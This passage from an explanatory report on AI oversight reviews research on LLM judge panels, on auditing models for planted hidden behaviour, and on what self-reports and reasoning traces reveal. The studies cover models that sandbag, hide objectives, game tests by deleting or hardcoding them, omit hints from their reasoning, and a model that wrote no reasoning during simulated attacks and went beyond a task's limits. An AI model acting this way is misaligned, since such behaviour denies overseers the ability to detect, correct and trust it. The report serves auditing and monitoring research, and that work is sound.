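Choosing judges from different companies makes a panel only somewhat more independent. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels, found a bigger gap, of 0.53 against 0.34. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when their developers and designs differ. An overseer who picks the best model from each company may therefore get a less independent panel.

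Panels can still be useful. The 21 configurations in *SynthAVE* were worth only about 2.6 votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge. Kohli's panel did no better than its best member, and the Colombian panel did worse, with 84.3 per cent accuracy against 90.5 per cent. However, finding the best member requires questions with known answers, which an overseer may not have.

### Judges that favour similar models

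A judge can also be biased towards the machine it is testing. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark other models' answers as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 per cent, against 41 for the small Qwen model).

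Shared errors explain at least part of this. A judge that would give the same wrong answer will mark it as correct, so it tends to miss the faults it shares with the model it is testing. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. Judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own company.

A model that favours its own family's answers may do so because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used four families of openly available models to judge pairs of answers. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers much more than other answers, but those answers were also the best on average. To account for quality, the paper compared the support that the same answers received from different judges. Qwen's answers got 62.0 per cent support from the Qwen judge and 54.4 per cent from the other three, a difference of 7.6 percentage points.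 All four families favoured their own answers, by between 3.4 and 8.4 points.

The order of the answers had a much larger effect. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the judges reversed their verdicts 55.4 per cent of the time. A judge that picks a different winner after the swap must have been wrong at least once. On average, 2.2 of the four judges reversed their verdict on each pair, but a panel of four can tolerate only one faulty member. An overseer can detect this fault from outside by asking every question with the answers in both orders.

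These four model families are fairly old, and newer judges may be less biased. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety that uses several leading models as judges, found no strong tendency for them to favour models from their own families. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the least stable when it judged alone.

How well a second model corrects the first judge also depends on which model is used. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) added misleading cues to questions, such as a statement of which answer the user preferred. A checker from the judge's own family corrected only a fraction of the resulting errors. Checkers from other families could do better, but the best choice depended on the type of cue.

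An overseer who wants to rely on a fault limit therefore has to measure it. One way is to plant errors in the work the panel judges and count how often more than t judges miss the same error. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against known answers, since a judge may be reliable about one model and lenient towards another. The results apply only to errors like the planted ones.

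A checker of a different kind may add more independence than a tenth language model. A program can run a piece of code to see whether it works, and the planning agent can check a route against a map, provided the route agents didn't use the same map.

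## Auditing an AI model for hidden behaviour with and without access to its internals

A panel of judges, however independent, can assess only the answers a model gives. If the model behaves well whenever someone tests it, every judge will approve it. Auditors try to find this kind of hidden behaviour, but researchers disagree about whether questioning the model is enough or whether auditors also need access to its weights and activations.

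Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter and tends to miss rare failures. These include backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. If the developer has put a filter between the model and its users, a black-box auditor can't tell whether the model is safe or the filter is catching its mistakes.

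An auditor with white-box access can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change the output, and use them to search for inputs that make the model fail. This search is a harder test for the model than guessing inputs. The auditor can also examine the activations for signs of what information the model has learned, or fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to bring out abilities that it doesn't normally show.

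Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum an auditor needs. Their main reason is that the evidence comes from the model people will use, whereas training documents don't fully determine how a model behaves. Black-box audits also take few enough resources to run continually. They add that a firm's human recruiters could fool an auditor by misreporting their preferences, whereas the results of a black-box AI audit are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice."

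The weights also belong to the actual model in use, so the argument about evidence is a reason to prefer black-box tests to training documents, but not to white-box access. Cen and Alur say that access to the weights is strictly stronger than black-box access, which they say is not always enough. The two positions therefore differ mostly on whether the extra access justifies the loss of secrecy and the money and expertise it requires. The guarantee is the weak point in Cen and Alur's case, because it assumes that a model behaves the same way during an audit as it does afterwards.

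### Behaviour that differs under test

A language model can behave well during an audit without doing so in real use if its inputs show that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro calls this regime leakage. The clues may include the structure and formatting of a prompt, the tools available, and whether the model keeps any memory of earlier exchanges. Santos-Grueiro cites experiments by Needham and colleagues in which language models distinguished tests from real use at rates well above chance, even after the researchers had removed the explicit signs.

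A longer and more thorough test may be easier for a model to recognise, because weak clues can add up. If the clues are independent and each points to the right answer only 60 per cent of the time, a model that goes by the majority will be right about 85 per cent of the time with 25 clues and about 98 per cent of the time with 101.

An auditor can make the clues less useful by drawing test inputs from real use, or can look inside the model for signs that it registers the difference between tests and real use. These signs need careful interpretation. Santos-Grueiro took models that behaved differently in two situations and trained them further to make it harder for a probe to read from one layer which situation the model was in. One model agreed with some users' scientific errors but not others', and this behaviour disappeared at about the point where the probe could no longer identify the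 situation. But models that wrote insecure code after a trigger stopped doing so even though the probe could still identify the situation.

A probe that detects a test signal therefore doesn't prove that the model acts on it. If the probe finds nothing, that shows only that this kind of probe couldn't read the signal in that layer. Santos-Grueiro recommends using such checks to supplement behavioural tests, not replace them.

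### Auditing games

Researchers can compare kinds of access by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, the model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its training scored it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective.

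That score doesn't show how much access an auditor needs, because the tools available to auditors varied. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that directly questioning the model never worked under realistic conditions, but that sparse autoencoders, which MIND uses to separate activations into features, could recover the objective. But Marks and colleagues also used two black-box techniques that Sheshadri and colleagues later turned into some of their best tools. The game also had no innocent models, so it couldn't measure how often the same methods would lead to a false accusation.

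*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could tell sandbagging models from innocent ones. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, and it matters because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on at least one task. Some of the three innocent models had odd habits that might look suspicious, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. From the start, they had the weights and a small reference model they knew to be honest, but at first they could not train the models or use gradients.

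The auditors relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. They classified one of the five models correctly, while coin tosses would have got two or three right on average. They were more than 90 per cent sure that each of the normal models was sandbagging. They also mistook one of the sandbagging models, codenamed Cedar, for a normal one, and wrote that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

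The auditors' expectations contributed to the false accusations. An innocent model called Yew was functionally the same as the small reference model but appeared larger, so the auditors expected it to do better and became suspicious when it didn't. They also expected prompts to improve a sandbagger's scores more than an honest model's, but several honest models improved at least as much as Cedar, sometimes after prompts unrelated to the task.

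The activations contained better evidence. The auditors had trained probes to distinguish the activations of a model told to be honest from those of one told to be dishonest. Cedar's probe scores were raised across many tasks, more consistently than any other model's. But the probes also reacted to double negatives, and they wrongly flagged an innocent model because the auditors had compared it with too small a sample of ordinary conversation. The auditors could not reliably separate these errors from the real signal, so they gave the probes little weight.

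In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. They trained a model on a single correct solution to a task and checked how much its score on that task rose. The table shows how their estimates changed.

| Model | Truth | Estimated chance of sandbagging, first phase | After access to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
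| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

Training revealed that Cedar was sandbagging and largely ruled it out for Maple, but the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time to train Oak on the one task where it was sandbagging. When Taylor and colleagues did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. However, training also raised the score of Baobab, which was not sandbagging, by 10 points on difficult science questions.

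Training on one correct solution removed sandbagging from both models that had it, so the method was more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. For now, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use it for removal. A developer who only wants to measure a model's true ability may not need to know whether the model was sandbagging.

Sheshadri and colleagues cite this game as a case in which black-box access was insufficient. The black-box methods the auditors relied on did fail, but the auditors also had the weights and still lost. The result also comes from only one team, whose opponents were trying to defeat it. In an easier practice game, auditing with mostly black-box methods caught one of two sandbaggers without a false accusation.

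### An AI investigator and 56 models

Auditing games with human investigators are slow, and nobody can replay one after learning the answer. AuditBench uses an AI investigator instead. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of their copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic.

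Each model learned one of these fourteen behaviours, either from example conversations or from invented documents describing the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. They made one model for each combination, 56 in total.

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questions a model until it has written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), then names ten possible hidden behaviours. The run succeeds if another language model judges any of the ten to be right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set. The current figures come from a rerun, because an error in the training data had caused some of the original models to write the user's replies as well as their own.

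Plain chat was always available, and the other 12 sets each added one tool.

| Tool | What it adds | Result over all models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | Nothing: the investigator sets instructions and holds conversations | 35.5% |
| Prefilling | The investigator writes the opening words of the model's reply | About 35%; 51.6% with a helper |
| User sampling | The model writes the user's next message | About 35%; 53.2% with a helper |
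| Text completion | The model continues a piece of text outside any conversation | About 35%; 58.0% with a helper |
| Petri | Another auditing program supplies its 50 most worrying conversations with the model | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | A second answer, produced after altering the activations | 22.3% |
| Steering towards confession | The same, with a change derived from prefilled confessions | Better than chat on 8 of 14 behaviours |
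| Sparse autoencoder | Descriptions of the features active inside the model | Little benefit |
| Logit lens | The words a middle layer would produce if it were the last | Little benefit |
| Activation oracle | Another model's descriptions of the activations | Better than chat on 8 of 14 behaviours |

The helper is a language model that writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. It was most clearly useful with the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. Its prompts made the target model write the user's side of many conversations, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different companies. The investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Plain chat rarely revealed it, and none of the white-box tools helped.

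In another case, the internals did help. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one version, the investigator found this in one run out of 16 using plain chat. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to AI governance, which led the investigator to ask about policy and succeed in eight runs. The investigator succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, but in 15 with either prefilling or text completion with a helper, neither of which involved reading activations.

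The value of the white-box tools depended on how the target model had learned its behaviour. With the milder secrecy training, success on document-trained models rose from 40.2 per cent with chat to an average of 46.9 per cent with the five white-box tools, while success on conversation-trained models was about 34 per cent either way. With the stronger secrecy training, success was lower with the white-box tools than with chat, by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on conversation-trained ones.

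The best black-box result also depends on how the model was trained. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on document-trained models with milder secrecy training and 82.6 per cent with stronger. Its overall average was 58.0 per cent, which implies a success rate of only about 31 per cent on conversation-trained models. This is probably because a model that learned its behaviour from documents will often describe it when asked to continue a document. On conversation-trained models with the stronger secrecy training, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

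Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which of these models best resembles a future model with a real hidden behaviour. Some behaviours may be harder to find than any in the benchmark. Lamerton and Roger found that black-box audits missed a narrow planted loyalty unless the auditors already knew whom it favoured, and detection rates stayed low even then.

### Black-box tools that a public chat window may not offer

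A chat program normally adds hidden markers to a conversation to show who is speaking, and it lets the user write only the user's part. Prefilling requires the auditor to write part of the model's reply, user sampling requires a prompt that ends where the user's turn begins, and text completion requires removing the markers. All three are black-box tools because the auditor never sees the weights or activations, but a public chat window may not allow any of them. An outside auditor with an ordinary account might be limited to the kinds of access that scored 35.5 and 30.9 per cent.

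The gap between plain chat and the best tool is therefore partly a difference in access. Companies can grant control over formatting much more easily than access to the weights, because it doesn't expose the model's design. But formatting control was of little use by itself, since the three formatting tools did no better than chat without a helper. None of the 13 sets combined the helper with plain chat, so AuditBench can't show how much of the improvement would have come from more varied questions alone.

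### Why good tools failed to help the investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour, without involving the investigator. Some tools did well on this check but did not improve the investigation.

One reason is that the investigator often didn't use them. In two-thirds of the runs where it could use text completion, it never tried it. When it used prefilling, it often made the model begin its response with words the model would probably have chosen anyway. The helper overcame this by producing many unusual prompts at once.

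Tools could also distract the investigator. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as with plain chat. In half of these runs, its questions followed up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The summaries helped it identify models that deferred to users even when the users were wrong, which it found in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with plain chat. But it found the models that withheld information to protect animals in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. Steering towards honesty was worse, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have.

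In other cases, the investigator had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for cheating. Petri's summaries described another model becoming more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the investigator mistook this for flattery.

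A person or a stronger model might have interpreted these clues correctly, so the white-box results partly reflect how well a small investigator model can use long, noisy output. But the auditors in the sandbagging game were human specialists, and they had similar trouble deciding what their probes meant.

### The effect of allowing ten guesses

A run counts as a success if any of the investigator's ten guesses is right, so the best tool's score of 58.0 per cent is the share of runs in which the hidden behaviour was somewhere on the list. A developer who received the list would still have to work out which guess was right. Picking one at random would succeed in only about 6 per cent of runs, although a sensible reader could probably do better.

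An investigator can also succeed under this rule by guessing without investigating. Flattery, self-promotion and encouraging emotional attachment are familiar faults in chatbots, and all three are among the 14 behaviours. An investigator that always listed them would succeed in 21 per cent of runs without asking a question. Part of the 35.5 per cent for plain chat may therefore come from good guesses. This matters less when comparing tools, because the investigator gets ten guesses with every set of tools.

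The more serious problem is that AuditBench does not penalise wrong guesses. It measures only whether the investigator finds the planted behaviour, and all 56 models have one. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test, which can fail by accusing an innocent model as well as by clearing a guilty one. The team that accused three innocent models of sandbagging would have lost no points under AuditBench's scoring.

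### When internals add evidence

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested when white-box tools reveal more than a model's own answers do. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each model received ten facts, but its rule used at most four. For example, a model might break a safety policy only if oversight was low, logging was off and the risk was high. A third of the models explained their rule truthfully, a third had no training in explaining it, and a third confidently cited facts that played no part in the decision.

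An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one extra tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions. When the model's explanations were truthful, black-box questioning did at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were missing or misleading, gradients improved the auditor's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens did not reliably help.

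Zhong and colleagues suggest that gradients show which facts affect the decision, while the other tools mostly show which facts the model has read. A model that reads all ten facts may have active features for all of them, even if only three affect its decision.

They also prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can help:

$$\text{greatest possible gain in accuracy} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} I}$$

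Here I is the information the tool's output gives about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor already knows from the model's answers and explanations. If I is zero, the tool can't improve the best possible prediction of that decision, however much else it reveals about the model. If I is 0.02, measured in units based on natural logarithms, the gain in accuracy is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points.

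These results depend on how the test models were built. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reports that training a behaviour into a model can also damage its general abilities. When the researchers retrained 80 of the Pando models by a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Its poor results may therefore be partly due to damaged test models. But narrow training can leave unusually clear traces in the activations, which would make white-box tools look better than they would on an ordinary model.

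AuditBench leaves much of Casper and colleagues' case untested. All its white-box tools read or alter activations, and none uses gradients to search for failures or fine-tunes the model. Gradients helped in Pando, and fine-tuning was the most effective method in the sandbagging game. The evidence is thin, with a gain of only a few points on small models in Pando and only five models in the game, but it suggests that auditors should ask for gradients and fine-tuning before they ask to read activations. De facto white-box access is enough for both, so the company wouldn't have to let anyone copy the weights.

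Internal access is likely to add work without benefit when the behaviour shows up in ordinary replies. Plain chat reliably revealed flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond, so an auditor looking for these has little reason to build a sparse autoencoder. Internal access is also likely to add little when the model explains its behaviour truthfully, but an auditor can't assume that a model with hidden behaviour will do so.

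The case for internal access is strongest when a model may recognise tests, or when a rare trigger may activate the behaviour. Asking more questions of the same kind won't solve either problem. Activations can suggest what to ask next, as they did with the models that were sceptical of regulation, whose later answers confirmed the suspicion. If the auditor wants to use activations as evidence in their own right, it would make sense to first try the tool that reads them on several models known to be honest and several with planted faults, including some with harmless but unusual habits.

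## Using what a machine reports about itself

An overseer that cannot read a machine's internals depends partly on what the machine discloses. Suppose a planning agent asks why a route agent sent it over a toll bridge. The table lists four kinds of evidence the route agent could offer, starting with the one that could most easily be false.

| Disclosure | What the route agent might supply | What could make it false |
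|---|---|---|
| Self-description | A statement that it always avoids tolls on request | The agent may not know how it behaves |
| Reasoning trace | The text it wrote while planning this route | The text may omit or disguise the step that mattered |
| Record | A log of which toll list it loaded, and when | The entry may have been wrong from the start, or somebody may have changed it before anyone else had a copy |
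| Attestation | A signed statement of which program ran | Somebody may have stolen the signing key or broken into the chip that holds it |

Evidence that is harder to fake also tends to explain less. A signed statement of which program ran doesn't show why the agent chose the bridge, but a truthful self-description might.

### Whether a model knows itself better than an observer does

An ordinary program can report its state exactly, because a programmer can make it print a variable. A language model's description of itself is generated like any other text it produces, and nothing guarantees that the text depends on the state it describes. Models are also trained on much text about how AI assistants behave, so they can give plausible answers without any information about themselves. An overseer therefore needs to know whether a model predicts itself better than an outsider with the same evidence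 would. Researchers call this advantage privileged access.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues devised what became the standard test. They trained Llama 70B on 30,000 examples to predict properties of its own answers, such as whether the next number it gave in a sequence would be odd or even. They then trained GPT-4o, a stronger model, on as many examples of Llama's behaviour. On new sets of prompts, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, by 49.4 per cent to 36.6 per cent. Training GPT-4o on more examples didn't close the gap, because its accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent.

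In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without telling it about the change. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time, so it wasn't just repeating what it had learned about itself earlier.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out the answer it would give and then identifies the requested property of that answer. Asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might internally produce "Fuji" and then answer "u". This would explain why the models failed on longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. The result has limited practical value because an overseer who can query the model can get a short answer by asking for it.

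The advantage disappeared when the task was to predict whether hints or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama, which matters more to an overseer. Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 per cent.

Later studies have reached different conclusions about how far privileged access extends. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found privileged access in three tasks: describing the model's internal features, predicting the effect of altering its activations, and predicting the effect of removing parts of its input. After training, each model explained itself better than other models explained it, including more capable ones. But models were also better at explaining other models that resembled them, so part of the advantage may come from similar internals.

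Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its decisions in similar cases. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for a patient who differs in one or two respects, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues measure how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivers:

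$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If the observer is right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 86 per cent with it, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, for a score of 0.3. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Explanations written by outside models that had given the same answer helped the observer less, even when those models were stronger.

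However, about 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car drive on, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve.

### Evidence that self-knowledge is mostly general knowledge

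Several studies that used versions of the cross-prediction test found that models had no consistent advantage in predicting their own behaviour. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested five model families and found that models were not consistently better at predicting whether their own answers would be correct than whether other models' answers would be. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Llama model to predict how changes to a prompt would affect an answer, and each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also compared Llama and Qwen models and found no consistent advantage.

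Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, studied broader tendencies by measuring how 12 models behaved in nine sets of tests, covering faults such as lying under pressure and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. They then asked each model to predict how often it would do these things in different situations. The table shows how well various predictions correlated with the measured behaviour, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 means no relation.

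| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A separate model, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the questions | 0.35 |
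| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The models' predictions were no worse when the question was about AI agents in general instead of the model itself, so the answers seem to reflect a general theory of how AI assistants behave. Asking about the model itself only made the answers more flattering. For harmful behaviour, the models' estimates for themselves were 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than for AI agents in general. The three newest models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

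The measured behaviour of other models is a good guide to how a model will behave only where models behave alike. On a test of how often agents broke the policies they were working under, almost all the variation was specific to each model, and the correlation with other models' behaviour was −0.09. An overseer would most need accurate self-reports here, but the models' self-reports had a correlation of only 0.11 with their behaviour, even when the models were shown the exact questions. However, the tasks were long, and the models saw only the opening state of each.

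A different kind of experiment tests whether a model can notice interference with its activations. The researcher adds a direction that represents a concept, such as bread, to the activations and asks the model whether it detects anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) counted a success only if the model reported the interference before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the interference from its own words. Some of Anthropic's Claude models succeeded some of the time.

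In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) repeated the experiment on openly available models and added cases where they left the model's activations alone but gave it an unusual prompt, such as one telling it that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected real interference with their activations better than chance, but they often reported interference in the added cases too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer, neither model could reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from altered activations. Such a model might detect that something is wrong with its state but could not locate the cause.

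The favourable results mostly concern what a model computes for one input, and the unfavourable ones mostly concern its tendencies over many situations. The split isn't clean, since *Would this change your answer?* also dealt with individual prompts. Still, it suggests that a model's account of one decision is useful as a hypothesis, which an overseer with query access can test by changing the input, as the researchers did when they swapped the men and women. It also suggests that a model's account of how it generally behaves adds little to what the overseer could learn from the model's record.

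### What a reasoning trace adds to a record of actions

A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. Unlike a self-description, a trace comes before the model acts, and the model often needs it to solve the problem. Suppose a coding agent deletes a test that its program has failed. A monitor that sees only the deletion can't tell whether the test was faulty or the agent was cheating. If the trace includes a plan to remove the test because the program can't pass it, a monitor that reads the trace can detect the cheating and explain the deletion.

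The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses "monitorability" to mean how well an overseer can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. According to its *Technical primer* (2026), the evidence can include actions, outputs and anything else available, so a trace is only one part of it.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, found that monitors that read traces outperformed monitors that saw only actions, and that longer traces usually made a model easier to monitor. A weak monitor watching a stronger agent also improved with more computation per case, and it improved faster if it could read the trace. Asking the agent follow-up questions and giving the monitor the resulting reasoning helped further.

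The study also describes how a developer can make monitoring easier by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model can match the larger one's ability, but it uses more computation overall.

These benefits go mainly to the developer and anyone the developer lets read the traces. Agents working together through the A2A protocol don't have to share their reasoning, so the planning agent would normally receive the route without the text that led to it.

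### How a trace can mislead

A machine's report of its reasoning can omit the main reason for its answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their traces. A monitor reading the other traces would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint.

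A model may also be able to solve the problem without writing anything down. A trace is most reliable when the model can't do the task without it, because the important steps then have to appear in the text. As models become able to do more steps internally, the trace becomes a less reliable basis for monitoring.

Finally, a model may be able to control what it writes. OpenAI measures this by giving a model instructions about its trace, such as not to use the word "chromosome" while reasoning about a genetics question. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't change its trace on request probably can't disguise it. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time on traces of 10,000 characters. An earlier model told to avoid the word "XOR" used it, noticed the mistake, and then used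 it four more times.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor. According to the Financial Express article *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra followed instructions to change its reasoning in 60.9 per cent of cases, up from 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. These figures are for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens and are not directly comparable with the March figure, because longer traces are harder for models to control.

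When the testers told Astra that they were monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less. In some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings, it wrote no reasoning and only used its tools, so a monitor would have only its actions to check. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can also fail when an AI's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

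A model that is harder to monitor does not necessarily behave worse. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found about half as many serious warning signs in Astra's behaviour as in GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reasoning traces can still be informative, too. When AISI tested whether Astra would attack systems outside the scope of a simulated task, the model often acknowledged in its reasoning that the task had limits, then went beyond them. An investigator reading such a trace would know the model had not simply misunderstood its instructions.

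The decline may continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models reason without a trace and how well they control their traces. Better initial training and some design changes improved reasoning without a trace, while reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text from other models could increase control. The research The Decoder described in March found that one kind of reinforcement learning greatly reduced control, so the effect probably depends on the details. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable.

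AISI reached a similar view from its own tests. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how overseers might lose the ability to audit, monitor and investigate AI systems. AISI then tracked the relevant properties in models it tested before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many were weakening, some faster than expected. Jordan Taylor, the lead author of both reports, has also given a more reassuring personal view, that around the time of the first report overseers could usually catch deliberate misbehaviour, for example because the trace revealed it or the model admitted it.

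Developers can make the problem worse by training models to produce acceptable traces. If training penalises a trace that mentions cheating, the model may stop cheating or may only stop mentioning it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) accepts that training the reasoning directly might still be right if the gain in safety outweighs the loss of monitorability.

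Outsiders can't easily check whether a new design lets a model do more of its reasoning internally, because companies keep their designs secret. Redwood Research proposes that companies work with third-party evaluators to report how much sequential reasoning their most capable models can do without writing it down. The evaluators could interview employees without having to see the designs, and employees would have a way to report false statements.

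For now, a monitor should treat a plan to cheat in a model's trace as strong evidence, because a model has little reason to invent one. A trace with nothing suspicious in it is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, and it will become weaker still as models gain control over what they write.

### Robot event recorders

A record made during operation doesn't depend on a machine's ability to describe itself. *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, 2017) proposes that robots carry the equivalent of a flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and relevant data on the robot's internal status. An investigator could then reconstruct what the robot sensed and did before an accident. More broadly, IEEE standard 7001 (2021) defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems, from 0 to 5, for each of several groups, including users and accident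 investigators. The standard gives buyers and regulators a common scale, but it does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to reach any particular level.

How much an investigator can learn from a recorder depends on what its designers chose to store. Motor commands alone wouldn't show why a controller closed the gripper early, but the recorder could also store activations, which would take fairly little space. Saving one of OpenVLA's activation vectors five times a second, at two bytes for each of its 4,096 numbers, would fill about 147 megabytes an hour. Interpreting the activations is harder. The investigator would need something like MIND and a working copy of the controller to build it from.

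A recorder can fail along with the robot. If it shares the robot's battery, a power failure will end the record at the moment an investigator most needs it. If it stores only the position the robot calculated, it will repeat any error in the calculation. A recorder with its own power supply and at least one sensor of its own would avoid both problems, but it would add weight and cost.

### A log that exposes later changes

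The owner of a robot may have a reason to edit its log after an accident. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns any data into a number of fixed length, which serves as its fingerprint. In a hash chain, the logging program calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so a change to one entry alters every fingerprint from that point on.

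Suppose a warehouse vehicle with a speed limit of 10 kilometres per hour records three speeds before a collision: 6, 14 and 3. A very simple hash function for this example multiplies the previous fingerprint by 17, adds the new speed, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. If the chain starts from 20, the first calculation is 17 × 20 + 6 = 346, which gives a fingerprint of 55. The table shows all three fingerprints, and what happens if somebody later changes the 14 to a 9.

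| Entry | Original speed | Original fingerprint | Edited speed | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 55 | 6 | 55 |
| 2 | 14 | 76 | 9 | 71 |
| 3 | 3 | 34 | 3 | 46 |

If the vehicle sent its last fingerprint, 34, to another machine right after the third entry, anyone can expose the change. They recalculate the chain from the edited log, get 46 and see that it doesn't match 34.

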